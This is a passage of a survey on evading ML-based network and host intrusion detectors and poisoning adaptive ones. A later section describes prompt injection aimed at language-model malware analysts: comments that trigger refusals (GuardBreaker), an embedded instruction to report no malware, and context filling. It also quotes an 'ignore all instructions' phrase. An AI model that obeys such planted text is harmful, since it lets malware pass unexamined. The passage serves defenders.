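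reward + γ × (best value expected from the next flow)

Zhang and colleagues set the discount factor γ, which determines how much future rewards count, to 0.001. If a correct label earns 1 point, all later rewards together add only about 0.001. The next flow was also chosen at random from the dataset, so the model's choice did not affect it. The model is in effect a classifier with an unusual loss function, and we can learn little from its weaknesses about a policy whose actions change the network.

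### Moving packets across time windows

Many detectors compute features for each time window rather than waiting for a flow to finish, which an attacker can exploit without changing any bytes. The Phantom State Attack, described in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026), shifts packets by fractions of a second so that they fall into a different window.

Suppose the windows last 2 seconds and a flow has 500-byte packets at 0.3, 1.1, 1.9, 2.1 and 3.0 seconds. The first window contains three packets and 1,500 bytes, and the second contains two packets and 1,000 bytes. If the attacker delays the third packet by 0.15 seconds, it arrives at 2.05 seconds. The first window now contains two packets and 1,000 bytes, and the second contains three packets and 1,500 bytes, although the packets and their order are unchanged.

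The method calculates how far each packet is from the nearest boundary and moves it just across, plus a small random amount. No packet moves further than a global limit, which ranged from 0.1 to 1 second, or further than the standard deviation of the gaps between packets in its flow. In the example, that standard deviation is about 0.28 seconds, so a delay of 0.15 seconds is allowed. A packet that can't reach a boundary within both limits stays where it is. The attacker doesn't need to query the model or have a copy of it, but does need a fair guess at how long the windows are and when they start.

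Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack against a random forest, XGBoost and a fully connected neural network, using two industrial datasets, ToN-IoT and DataSense. They shifted the timestamps of recorded packets, reassigned the packets to 2-second windows and recomputed five features for each window: packet count, bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. This is closer to real traffic than editing the features directly, although no live machine sent the delayed packets.

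The table shows the attack success rate at the largest budget, 1 second, averaged over five runs. It leaves out the man-in-the-middle category in each dataset, because only about 16 flows qualified.

| Dataset | Attack category | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT | Backdoor | 22.5% | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| ToN-IoT | Ransomware | 6.1% | 40.7% | 5.6% |
| ToN-IoT | Denial of service | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
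| ToN-IoT | Distributed denial of service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ToN-IoT | Scanning | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| ToN-IoT | Password | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DataSense | Distributed denial of service | 86.7% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| DataSense | Denial of service | 79.4% | 91.4% | 81.1% |
| DataSense | Brute force | 28.8% | 65.0% | 26.5% |
| DataSense | Reconnaissance | 5.7% | 61.4% | 7.0% |
| DataSense | Malware | 10.4% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
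| DataSense | Web | 7.9% | 13.4% | 6.4% |

Adversarial changes don't affect the detection of distributed denial of service in ToN-IoT, but they hide it almost completely in DataSense. Ennaji and colleagues explain that the DataSense attack ties up a server by holding many slow connections open rather than flooding it. Its packets are so sparse that moving one can transform a window, while moving a handful makes no difference in a window with thousands of packets.

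Sparse traffic also complicates the scoring. If a window contains one packet and the attacker moves it, the window is empty and the software creates no record of it. The main success measure counts this as an evasion, and Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that emptied windows account for part of the success in the two DataSense denial-of-service categories. They also define a stricter measure that covers only the windows that survive. The moved packet is now in the next window, where the model may still flag it. A defender who needs only one alert per connection might therefore lose very little, so 96% is best read as an upper limit.

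The neural network was the easiest to fool in most categories, but it was also less accurate to begin with in several of them. Its results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points for brute force and 19 for ransomware.

Ennaji and colleagues also ran four detectors designed to notice tampering with timing, and report the results for the ToN-IoT backdoor traffic. With a budget of 0.1 seconds, 83.6% of the altered traffic got past all four detectors. With a budget of 1 second, only 34.0% did. A clock-drift detector, which compares when packets arrive with when they should have arrived, accounted for most of this drop. A monitor of the gaps between packets missed more than 91% throughout, partly because it allows each flow its usual variation and the attack is designed to stay within that range. At the 1-second budget, the attack hid about a fifth of the backdoor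 windows from the main models, but the timing detectors caught about two-thirds of the altered traffic.

For comparison, they attacked the random forest's features directly, using repeated queries to the model. This method succeeded more often on the backdoor traffic but used 29,120 queries. Across seven ToN-IoT categories, the number ranged from 10 to 328,870. Many of its altered windows were also arithmetically impossible, with roughly 44% to 67% failing a consistency check. Some Phantom State windows failed the same check, with a rate of up to 47.7% for ransomware. Software had computed those windows from an actual sequence of packets, so they probably failed because the check works badly on windows with few packets, not because the traffic was impossible.

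TANTRA, an older timing attack, trains a neural network on the delays between harmless packets in the target's network, then sends the attack traffic with similar delays. Ennaji and colleagues report that it evaded three anomaly detectors 99.99% of the time on average, across eight attacks. Unlike the Phantom State Attack, it needs a recording of harmless traffic from inside the network. It also places no limit on how far a packet moves from its original time, and a long enough delay could defeat the purpose of the attack.

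### Padding and delaying blind

Attackers who can't see alerts and know little about the model may pad or delay their traffic without knowing whether this will evade detection. In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues (2026) tested this on Modbus TCP, a protocol that factories and power plants use to read sensors and send commands. Its messages carry no authentication or encryption, so any machine on the network can forge them.

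The attacker in the experiment knew that a learned detector was in use but didn't know its exact features or settings and never saw its output. One strategy delayed packets by a limited amount while keeping them in order. The other added junk bytes to the end of messages and corrected the length field in the header. Both stayed within the protocol's limits, including its maximum packet length. The tests placed the attacker in three positions: outside the industrial network, at an operator's console, and at a device in the field. The targets were a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model.

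The detection rate fell below one half in 31 of 45 cases, even though the models had been almost perfect on unaltered traffic. That is a strong result for an attacker with so little information, but the setting helps explain it. Modbus machines usually poll each other on a fixed schedule, so their traffic is very regular. A classifier trained on such traffic may draw tight boundaries around the exact sizes and gaps in its examples, so that almost any change can push an attack outside them. Galli and colleagues made the changes in recorded captures, so the detection rates alone don't show that a real controller would accept a padded message.

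Blind changes can also backfire. In the invented detector above, adding 50 bytes to each of the 10 packets raises the average size to 550 bytes and the score from 1.5 to 1.6. Adding ten small packets also raises the score to 1.6. Stretching the original flow from 2 to 4 seconds lowers it to 1.25, which removes the alert. An attacker who can't see the score can't tell which of these changes to choose. The risk is greater with an anomaly detector, particularly on a network as regular as a Modbus one, because an unusual delay may itself trigger an alert.

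A change that evades a detector may stop working as normal traffic shifts. Padding packets to 210 bytes evaded the anomaly detector in the first section. If new software makes normal packets larger and the owner retrains that detector, it may accept only 400 to 1,000 bytes, and the same padding will raise an alert. Concept drift can also help the attacker, for instance if harmless traffic comes to resemble the padded attack, but a blind attacker will not learn of the change in either case.

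Anyone sending live traffic also has to choose each packet before the flow is over, even though many features describe the complete flow. Tan and colleagues therefore predicted the flow's features as it progressed and trained a program to choose the next change. Ennaji and colleagues, reviewing earlier attacks in the Phantom State paper, report a success rate of at least 64.2% for this method against most of the classifiers tested. The program learned from the classifiers' verdicts, which a blind attacker doesn't have.

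### Learning about the target from outside

Adv-Bot (Debicha and colleagues, 2023) is an attack that uses surrogate models to disguise botnet traffic, the messages between hijacked computers and whoever controls them. It changes a flow's packet counts, byte counts and duration, then applies a projection that moves the result to values that satisfy the protocol's rules and the relations between features. The idea is the same as in PGD, except that the permitted set contains only valid flows rather than all points within a certain distance.

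The projection addresses the consistency of the features, but the attacker still has to build a surrogate close enough to the target. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) count this dependence as a weakness in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*. An attacker who has watched a company's network for weeks might have suitable training data, but one trying to get in for the first time probably would not.

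Their own method tries to avoid using a surrogate. The attacker makes small random changes to traffic and monitors the detector's response time, processor use, memory use, dropped packets and processing delay for signs that it is working harder. The attacker then uses statistical tests to find when these readings shift and which traffic features best predict the shifts. In their experiment, the tests identified duration, total packets, bytes per second and packets per second. The attacker then perturbs those four features.

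The target was a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Its accuracy fell from 99.25% to 48%, and the share of attacks it detected fell from 97% to 44%. An additional anomaly detector found only 16% of the altered traffic.

The method is hard to carry out as described. Processor and memory readings come from the machine that runs the detector, and an outsider has no obvious way to obtain them. An intruder who could read them would already have access to one of the best-defended machines in the network. Delays in a passive sensor also don't slow the traffic that the attacker can observe.

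An intruder probably could not send traffic matching the altered records either. The published procedure adds a separate amount to each of the four features, although packets per second must equal total packets divided by duration. It also alters every record, whether hostile or harmless. The precision and detection rate after the attack are consistent with a test set that was half harmless, in which the detector wrongly flagged about 48% of the harmless flows. An intruder cannot control other people's traffic and has no reason to make it look hostile. The fall in detection, from 97% to 44%, is therefore a better measure of evasion than the fall in accuracy, but it still applies only to altered feature values.

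### Imitating the statistics of real traffic

Kumar and colleagues designed NetDiffuser to produce plausible adversarial flows. It uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. During training, software adds random noise to real flows until nothing recognisable is left, and the model learns to reverse the process one step at a time. To build an attack, NetDiffuser adds noise to a flow and then removes it gradually. After each denoising step, it changes some features slightly to mislead the detector, using FGSM, PGD or a similar method. The next denoising step moves the flow back towards realistic values.

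The nudges apply only to features that depend weakly on the others. Kumar and colleagues find these automatically by measuring the correlation between each pair of features and grouping the correlated ones. On their three datasets, this left 16 of 39, 30 of 77 and 27 of 78 features to perturb. Earlier studies had mostly relied on experts to choose the features.

Two features can be weakly correlated across a dataset and still depend on each other within a single flow. Kumar and colleagues treat the smallest packet length, among other features, as relatively independent. But if all 10 packets in the example flow have 500 bytes and the attacker wants a minimum of 100, shrinking one packet to 100 bytes also lowers the average to 460. They acknowledge this kind of influence but consider it weak enough to ignore. The noise-removal steps can also change features outside the chosen group. The method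 produces a list of features, not packets, so it doesn't show that anyone could send the result or that it would still carry out the attack.

The reported success rates also need careful interpretation. Kumar and colleagues placed a tamper detector, MANDA, in front of the model to filter out altered inputs, and measured success by how far accuracy had fallen after filtering. The table shows the results for a small neural network on the UNSW-NB15 dataset.

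| | FGSM | NetDiffuser with FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy after the attack, no filter | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy after the attack, with filter | 62.2% | 46.8% |
| Reported success rate | 30.2% | 47.5% |

In this test, plain FGSM is a much stronger attack than NetDiffuser when there is no filter. FGSM cuts accuracy by 82% of its original value, and NetDiffuser cuts it by 26%. NetDiffuser is stronger only when the filter is in place. The filter removes many of the FGSM inputs, but with NetDiffuser it makes accuracy worse, presumably because it discards flows that the model would have labelled correctly.

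NetDiffuser does make altered flows resemble unaltered ones. MANDA's score for telling the two apart fell from 0.92 to 0.76, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A second tamper detector's score fell from 0.998 to 0.502. Average distances between the altered and original data also shrank, in this case to about an eighth of the distance under FGSM. Kumar and colleagues had full access to the model under attack, and suggest that the method would also work with a surrogate model or with queries.

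### When the readings must obey physics

Some industrial detectors analyze measurements from a physical process, such as temperatures and water levels, instead of packet sizes. An attacker who alters these measurements has to keep them consistent with the laws of physics as well as the rules of a protocol. In *FEVA-ICS*, Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this setting and used it to test 14 detectors.

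Their attacker sits between the sensors and the controllers and can change the readings on the way, but can't directly change the commands that open valves or start pumps. Those commands are often just on or off, which leaves no room for a small perturbation. The attacker can see whether the detector raises an alert but doesn't know what type of model it uses or how it prepares the data. The attacker may aim to hide an attack on the plant or to cause so many false alarms that operators stop paying attention.

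Ghosh and colleagues require altered readings to stay within each sensor's valid range and to remain consistent with related sensors. For example, if a pump adds 10 litres of water a second to a tank with a base of 2 square metres, it adds 600 litres in a minute and the level rises by 30 centimetres. An attacker who reports a steady level to make the tank overflow also has to falsify the flow reading, and perhaps others further along the pipe. If the flow sensor still showed 10 litres a second coming in and nothing going out, the two readings would contradict each other, and even a hand-written rule would catch it.

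The readings must also be consistent over time. Many detectors use overlapping windows, so the same measurement appears in several inputs. Suppose each window contains three readings and moves forward by one. The third reading of the first window is then the second reading of the next and the first reading of the one after that. Software that attacks each window separately could give that reading three different values, but a real sensor reports only one. A false value that hides the attack in one window may expose it in another. Ghosh and colleagues note that earlier studies often ignored this constraint or tested only detectors whose windows don't overlap.

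They compared two approaches under these rules. The first trained a surrogate on similar data, attacked it with FGSM and PGD, and transferred the results to the detector. The second, CorrShift, queried the detector and shifted related sensor readings together to preserve their correlations. CorrShift was consistently more effective and worked across more types of detector. That fits the tank example, where changing one sensor alone creates a contradiction. But CorrShift requires the attacker to learn whether each attempt raised an alert, and in many plants only the operators would know that.

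An attacker may not need to control many sensors. The Phantom State paper, by Ennaji and colleagues, describes an experiment in which Zizzo and colleagues hid attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. That attacker had access to the model's gradients. Replaying old, normal readings was less reliable. In experiments by Erba and colleagues, replay worked poorly when the attacker controlled fewer than 95% of the features, because readings from the unaltered sensors no longer matched the recording.

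## Changes to host activity, settings and files

An intruder who controls a program on a machine can try to mislead the defences that monitor it by surrounding harmful actions with ordinary ones, changing the settings that determine what the defences record, or putting text in a file to mislead a language model that analyses the file. All three methods leave the harmful action largely unchanged.

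### Hiding an attack among ordinary system calls

Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to open files, send data or start other programs. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues described a detector that learned the short runs of system calls a program normally makes. In its usual form, the detector stored every run of six consecutive calls from a period without attacks, then counted the runs in new activity that were not in the store.

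A toy version of the detector stores runs of three system calls. If a program repeatedly opens a file, reads it, writes to it and closes it, the store holds open-read-write, read-write-close, write-close-open and close-open-read. Suppose an intruder takes over the program just after it closes a file, then opens another file, writes to it without reading it, and closes it. This produces close-open-write and open-write-close, neither of which is in the store, so the detector raises an alert. The intruder can avoid the alert by adding a read of zero bytes before the write. This read has no other effect, but it makes every run match one in the store.

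In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), Wagner and Soto named this kind of attack and worked out how to search for it. They found that nearly every system call can serve as filler, because a call with an invalid argument usually fails without doing anything, and the detectors they knew of ignored whether a call had succeeded. Almost all of those detectors also ignored the arguments, so opening a shared library looked the same as opening the password file. Later detectors that examine arguments can distinguish the two.

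A mimicry attack exists exactly when the detector accepts at least one call sequence that achieves the intruder's goal, counting all the versions with filler. The set of sequences the detector accepts and the set that achieve the goal can each be written as a finite-state machine, which is a diagram of states and permitted steps. A computer can quickly check whether two such machines share a sequence. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, the check took less than a second.

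They tested the method on pH, a descendant of Forrest's detector that also slows down suspicious programs. They trained it on two days of file downloads from a server program, then took an existing attack on that server and searched for a version that pH would accept. They found none, because three of the attack's calls could not be reached through any normal run. So they changed the attack to add a hidden administrator account, which took eight calls, instead of opening an interactive session. The search then found a sequence of about 135 calls that contained those eight and matched the store completely.

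Wagner and Soto checked this sequence against the stored runs but did not build a working attack from it. They assumed that the intruder knew the detector's method and roughly what it had stored. They considered this realistic because the same software behaves similarly on similar machines, so an intruder could learn the normal runs from a copy. The failed first search shows that a precise model of normal behaviour can rule out a particular attack, although the model did not rule out a different attack that did similar harm.

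### Detectors that read provenance graphs

Newer host-based detectors get more context from provenance graphs. The nodes of a provenance graph are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is a recorded event, such as one process starting another or accessing a file. If a browser saves a file that later runs as a new process and contacts an unfamiliar server, the graph links all three events, even if they happen days apart.

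These graphs can contain millions of edges, so many detectors cut each graph into pieces, summarise the pieces as a list of numbers, and measure how far that list is from the lists for normal graphs. An intruder can distort the summary by adding ordinary activity. If 10 of the 100 pieces in an attack graph are unusual, adding 900 ordinary pieces lowers the unusual share from 10% to 1%, although every harmful event is still there.

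*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that used this weakness against five detectors. The simulated attacker took control of a process, started further processes from it, and had those imitate activity from the detector's training data. All five detectors missed every altered attack. The table shows roughly how many edges the attacker had to add for three of the detectors, on a dataset of simple recorded sessions and on a more realistic one from the US defence research agency DARPA.

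| Detector | What it compares | Edges added, simple sessions | Edges added, DARPA data |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | All the pieces of the graph | 250,000 to 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | How often each kind of piece occurs | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | The 20 rarest paths | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The quarter of a million extra events brought an attack up to the size of a normal session in the first dataset, where normal sessions averaged 295,000 edges and attacks only 28,000. In the DARPA data, 80,000 edges were less than 2% of all activity. Choosing the pieces more carefully also reduced the number of edges needed to evade StreamSpot in the simple sessions to 40,000.

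ProvDetector was the easiest to evade because it examines little of the graph. It picks the 20 rarest paths and raises an alert if at least three of them look abnormal. Goyal and colleagues found a harmless path that was even rarer than those in the attack and repeated it 18 times. The copies filled 18 of the 20 places, leaving only two for paths from the attack.

The 100% success rate covers fewer kinds of attack than it appears to, because the simple dataset contains one attack, recorded 100 times. Goyal and colleagues also had to rebuild one of the five detectors and wrote another from a published design. However, the evasion still worked when they guessed the detectors' settings wrongly, and a combination of methods fooled all three detectors in the table at once.

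*Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023) presents ProvNinja, which tries to add less activity and replaces rare events with chains of common ones. It measures an event's regularity by dividing the number of times the event has happened by the number of similar events from the same program. Suppose a spreadsheet program has started other programs 1,000 times, but has started a script interpreter only twice. Starting the interpreter has a regularity of 0.002. If the spreadsheet program has started a certain helper 400 times, and the helper often starts the interpreter, the intruder can reach the interpreter through the helper, and the first step has a regularity of 0.4. ProvNinja then gives each added program its usual file and network activity to keep it from standing out in the graph.

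Mukherjee and colleagues trained detectors on 13 months of activity from 86 machines. Adversarial changes reduced average recall, the share of attacks detected, from 90% to 44% for two detectors that analyzed whole graphs and from 91% to 34% for two that analyzed paths. Random substitutions had little effect.

Recall depended heavily on how much the attacker knew. Average recall across those four detectors and a fifth was 34% against an attacker with full access to the model and 41% against one who could only query it. It was 71% against an attacker who had public data but could not query the model. Public data describes other people's machines, and many of the substitutions that looked ordinary in that data were unusual on the defender's machines.

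Most of the substitutions were also impractical. Mukherjee and colleagues checked 211 candidate attacks against Pierazzi and colleagues' constraints on real objects, and 22 passed. The rest had problems such as a missing program, insufficient privileges or a window that would flash up on the user's screen. Some of them could have run but would have drawn attention. The researchers generated the same number of variants for the recall tests on their two staged intrusions, so those recall figures seem to include many attacks that a careful intruder would not have used.

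### Newer detectors and a newer attack

The detectors that Goyal and colleagues defeated mostly judged whole graphs or paths. Many newer ones judge each node separately, so an intruder can't hide a suspicious process just by adding ordinary activity elsewhere. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 report that new designs withstand mimicry.

MirGuard, by Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), trains on altered copies of normal graphs and learns to represent each copy much like the original. The alterations follow the logic of the system. For example, they never connect a file directly to a network address. In the heaviest test of added edges, on one DARPA dataset, MirGuard's F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct, with 1 being perfect) fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The scores of three earlier detectors fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.49–0.66. MirGuard's lowest score across all the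 tests was 0.87.

That is a large improvement, but the attacks added edges and changed node features, which MirGuard's training also does. The result is therefore little evidence of how well MirGuard would withstand an attack designed to get around that training. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports a similar gain from adding successful evasions to a detector's training data, again measured against evasions made by an earlier method.

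*ProvAgent* (2026) describes a detector that learns how each kind of program normally behaves. If an intruder makes a non-browser process imitate a browser, the extra activity should look abnormal for that process. Detection stayed stable against Goyal and colleagues' published attack code. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reports only a modest loss of accuracy after the same attack added 1,000 to 5,000 edges. This was a fairly light test, since Goyal and colleagues needed at least 9,000 edges against the older detectors, although the number needed depends on the detector and the data.

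The attack in these last two evaluations was three years old and was designed for detectors that worked differently. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban used a newer attack, Contorter, against detectors that judge individual nodes. For each malicious node, Contorter looks for a node of the same type that the detector represents similarly and confidently labels harmless, and that is in fact harmless. It then copies that node's events onto the malicious one. For instance, a malicious process might load the same libraries and read the same files as an ordinary script.

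Contorter cut recall by an average of 59 percentage points across four detectors and seven sets of DARPA data. The drop differed sharply between the older E3 data and OpTC, which comes from a larger simulated company network. The table shows the share of malicious nodes detected before and after the attack.

| Detector | E3, before | E3, after | OpTC, before | OpTC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 93% | 7% | 29% | 18% |
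| NodLink | 83% | 11% | 66% | 3% |
| Threatrace | 98% | 12% | 78% | 72% |
| Magic | 99% | 2% | 75% | 61% |

On OpTC, only NodLink collapsed, but the other systems' results are poor evidence of robustness. Flash missed most malicious nodes before anyone altered them, and Threatrace wrongly flagged more than 60% of harmless nodes. On one E3 dataset, evading Threatrace raised its false positive rate from 12% to 75%, which any operator would notice.

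Those results assume that the attacker can find out which detector is in use and check whether each change works. Without this knowledge, the attacker chose nodes by type and number of events alone. According to the paper's text, recall then fell by 41%, but the figures in its table give an average drop of about 38 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues also tried to run one attack's added events on a Windows test machine, and 81% succeeded. Most of the rest referred to files or network addresses that no longer existed. The test showed that the events were possible, but the researchers measured evasion on the recorded datasets.

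Detectors that build graphs from network connections have had less testing of this kind. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that the studies it examined used only unaltered traffic. Its researchers tried to hide attacks by adding connections around them, but some detectors had already missed every attack at their normal thresholds. Such a detector would have an evasion rate of zero despite being useless, because it had detected no attacks that could then be hidden.

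### Changing what the defence records

MirGuard and Contorter assume the logs are intact. For *SoK*, a survey of temporal reasoning in host-based detectors, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) checked 38 papers on provenance-based detectors. In 28 of them, the researchers trusted the recorded evidence or excluded tampering from their scope. None of the 38 identifies which conclusions would still hold if records were deleted, delayed or forged.

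An intruder who can change a setting may not have to forge anything. In the earlier notation, x = φ(z), mimicry changes the activity z, whereas changing a setting alters φ or the threshold τ, so the intruder can leave the attack unchanged.

Sampling shows how much one number can matter. On busy networks, sensors often examine only a fraction of packets. If a sensor picks each packet with probability p, the chance that it sees at least one packet from a flow of n is

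1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sensor that samples one packet in 10 has an 88% chance of catching at least one packet from a 20-packet flow, but only an 18% chance if it samples one in 100. A flood of 10,000 packets would still yield about 100 samples at the lower rate, so lowering the rate mainly hides short connections. If the software doesn't scale the counts back up, every flow also seems ten times smaller, and a model trained at the old rate may raise a burst of false alarms.

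Other settings can have a similar effect:

- **Threshold.** Raising τ from 0.80 to 0.85 removes every alert that scores between the two values, including the one for the laptop's flow in the first section. Operators may welcome the quieter queue.
- **Log level.** If a machine stops recording when one process starts another, a provenance graph loses the edge between them. The download and the theft that followed may end up in separate pieces, neither of which looks unusual.
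- **Exclusions.** Administrators often tell security software to skip a folder, for example because scanning slows down a backup program. Anything an intruder puts in that folder also goes unscanned.
- **Clocks.** Detectors that put events in order depend on the machines' clocks. If two clocks can each be wrong by up to 5 seconds, timestamps 8 seconds apart can't prove which event came first. Heinzl and Nissl point out that an attacker can shift a clock by interfering with time synchronisation, without controlling the machine.

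Most of these changes require administrator rights on the sensor, the log collector or the server that distributes settings. An outsider sending traffic does not have these rights. Someone who does could often switch the defence off, but a missing sensor usually triggers an alarm. A sensor with a lower sampling rate continues to report that it is working.

Signing settings makes unauthorised changes harder. The owner signs each approved configuration with a secret key kept on another machine, and the sensor rejects any configuration without a valid signature. If an intruder edits the sampling rate from 10 to 100, the signature no longer matches. A change record shows who changed a setting, when, and the old and new values. It needs to be on a separate system that allows entries to be added but not edited, or the intruder could erase the evidence. Software can compare the running settings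 with the last approved version every few minutes.

Neither safeguard helps if the intruder steals the signing key or persuades an administrator to approve the change. A fully compromised sensor could also report the approved settings while using others. Defenders can catch some of these cases by sending known traffic and counting how much of it the sensor records. If they send 100 harmless test flows of 20 packets each, a sensor that samples one packet in 10 should record packets from about 88 of them. If it records packets from only 18, the sampling rate is probably wrong, whatever the settings file contains.

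Heinzl and Nissl describe tamper-evident auditing, which reveals changes made to log records after the system has stored them. It requires some part of the machine to remain trustworthy, and it can't recover an event that the machine never recorded. If an attacker controls every sensor, the records alone can't prove that an unrecorded event took place.

Intruders do attack security tools in practice. The security company ESET has documented many "EDR killers", programs that disable the security software on a machine. People who investigate intrusions are also familiar with malware that adds its own folder to an exclusion list. The sampling and threshold examples above, by contrast, are hypothetical calculations of what a small change could do to a learned detector.

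### Text aimed at language models

Security teams now use large language models to explain what suspicious files do. The model receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together, and it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. This is a form of prompt injection. An attacker can put the sentence in a comment, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, so the malware works as before.

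ESET found a malware-downloading script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group added the request so that a language model would refuse to continue before reaching the harmful code, and named the technique GuardBreaker. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group typically targets transport and energy organisations and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

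In 2025, before GuardBreaker, Check Point Research described a program, apparently a test, with an instruction telling an AI analyst to report that it had found no malware. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* covered spyware with text about nuclear and biological weapons at the top of the file. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once) before the model reached the malicious part.

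The best measurements come from *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), a study by the security research group Cisco Talos. Fetterman traced these methods through four malware families and 84 samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest was a simple remote-access script with a two-line comment that it was harmless. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

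In Fetterman's tests, the most effective techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. That is a reasonable success rate for adding two lines of text, but when the trick fails, the added comment is a good reason to look more closely at the file. The model has to be able to read the comment, so other software can find it too, and ordinary programs rarely contain messages addressed to an AI analyst.

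GuardBreaker is not publicly known to have fooled any commercial product. ESET names none, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), an anonymous news article from September, says that public reports had not identified a model or product that the technique had bypassed. The comment is evidence of what the group intended. Fetterman's tests show that similar text can mislead some language models some of the time, but they don't establish that a particular company's scanner let malware through.

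A refusal can do damage, depending on how the surrounding software handles it. Suppose a scanner blocks a file if the model's answer contains the word "malicious" and allows it otherwise. A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the scanner allows the file even though the model hasn't examined the code. The same thing happens if the model runs out of space, returns an error or takes too long. The scanner needs a third result, "not analysed", for files it should hold for other checks.

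A language model's refusal to analyze a file doesn't prove that the file is malicious, since a harmless document about weapons control might also cause a refusal. ESET recommends running further checks when the model gives no answer, and not letting any single language model declare code safe. Other tools can compare the file with known malware, or run it in an isolated environment and record what it does, which a comment about nuclear weapons doesn't change.

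Removing comments before the model reads the file would stop GuardBreaker in its current form. It would not have removed the instruction that Check Point found, which was in a text string inside the program. Fetterman recommends designing the analysis so that the model treats text from a sample only as evidence, never as an instruction. ESET warns that current language models cannot reliably tell the two apart, so the software around the model must still handle cases in which it follows instructions in the file or gives no answer.

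## Corrupting the data that an adaptive defence learns from

The attacks described so far leave the model unchanged. Regular retraining can defeat an evasion prepared against an older model, but it also lets the attacker's traffic into the training set. An attacker can send harmless-looking traffic for weeks to change what the model classifies as normal, and then attack.

### Moving the centre of normal

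Centroid anomaly detection is one of the simplest methods that can learn continuously. The detector keeps an average of recent activity, called the centre, and raises an alert for any point more than a fixed distance from it. Suppose that distance is 1, and the centre moves 5% of the way towards each point the detector accepts. Rejected points don't affect the centre, so an attacker can't move it by sending an extreme point.

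An intruder wants to send an attack that lies 2.5 from the centre. They begin with a harmless point at the edge of the accepted region, at distance 1 in the direction of the attack. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves 0.05 towards the attack. The edge moves too, so the next point can lie 1.05 from the original centre, and it moves the centre by another 0.05. If the intruder supplies every point, the centre moves by 1.5 in 30 steps, which brings the attack within the accepted distance. None of these points raises an alert.

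Honest traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose the intruder supplies a fifth of the points, in random order, and all the others stay at the original centre. When the centre has moved a distance D, an intruder's point adds 0.05 and an honest point removes 0.05 × D. The average change per step is

0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.05 × D = 0.01 − 0.04D

This is zero when D = 0.25. On average the centre reaches 0.20 after 40 steps and then stalls near 0.25, however long the intruder continues. It fluctuates around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.09, because the intruder's points sometimes arrive close together. A patient intruder might move the centre to 0.4 by luck, but moving it to 1.5 is practically impossible.

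### How the attacker's share limits the damage

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the general result. If ν is the attacker's share of the traffic, the average displacement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

measured in multiples of the accepted distance. A share of 5% gives a limit of 0.05, a share of 20% gives 0.25, and a share of 50% gives 1. The proof assumes an attacker who always knows exactly where the centre is, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

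The detector's memory affects the speed of the attack but not this limit. A detector whose centre moves 5% of the way towards each new point has a memory of about 20 points. An attacker who supplies every point needs 40 points to move that centre by 2, but would need 4,000 if the memory were 2,000 points. A detector that keeps all its past points becomes steadily harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. If it starts with 20 points, moving its centre by 2 takes at least 128 poisoned points, and moving it by 5 takes at least 2,948. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data, which are the reason for updating it.

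The limit of ν / (1 − ν) holds only while the detector accepts all the honest points. If the centre moves far enough, some honest points fall outside the accepted distance, raise false alarms and stop pulling the centre back. The attacker's share of the accepted points then grows, and the centre moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a cut-off. When the false positive rate exceeds a chosen level, the owner restores a safe earlier version and pauses the updates. With a cut-off of 0.5% and an attacker's share of 20%, the limit rises only from 0.25 to about 0.256.

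Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. Hiding these attacks required moving the centre by only 0.06 to 0.18 of the accepted distance. By the formula, an attacker would need to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to do this. In simulation, the attack with the predicted share of 15.2% succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The required shares are small because Kloft and Laskov had made the attacks resemble ordinary requests in everything but the harmful content, so the attacks lay just outside the boundary.

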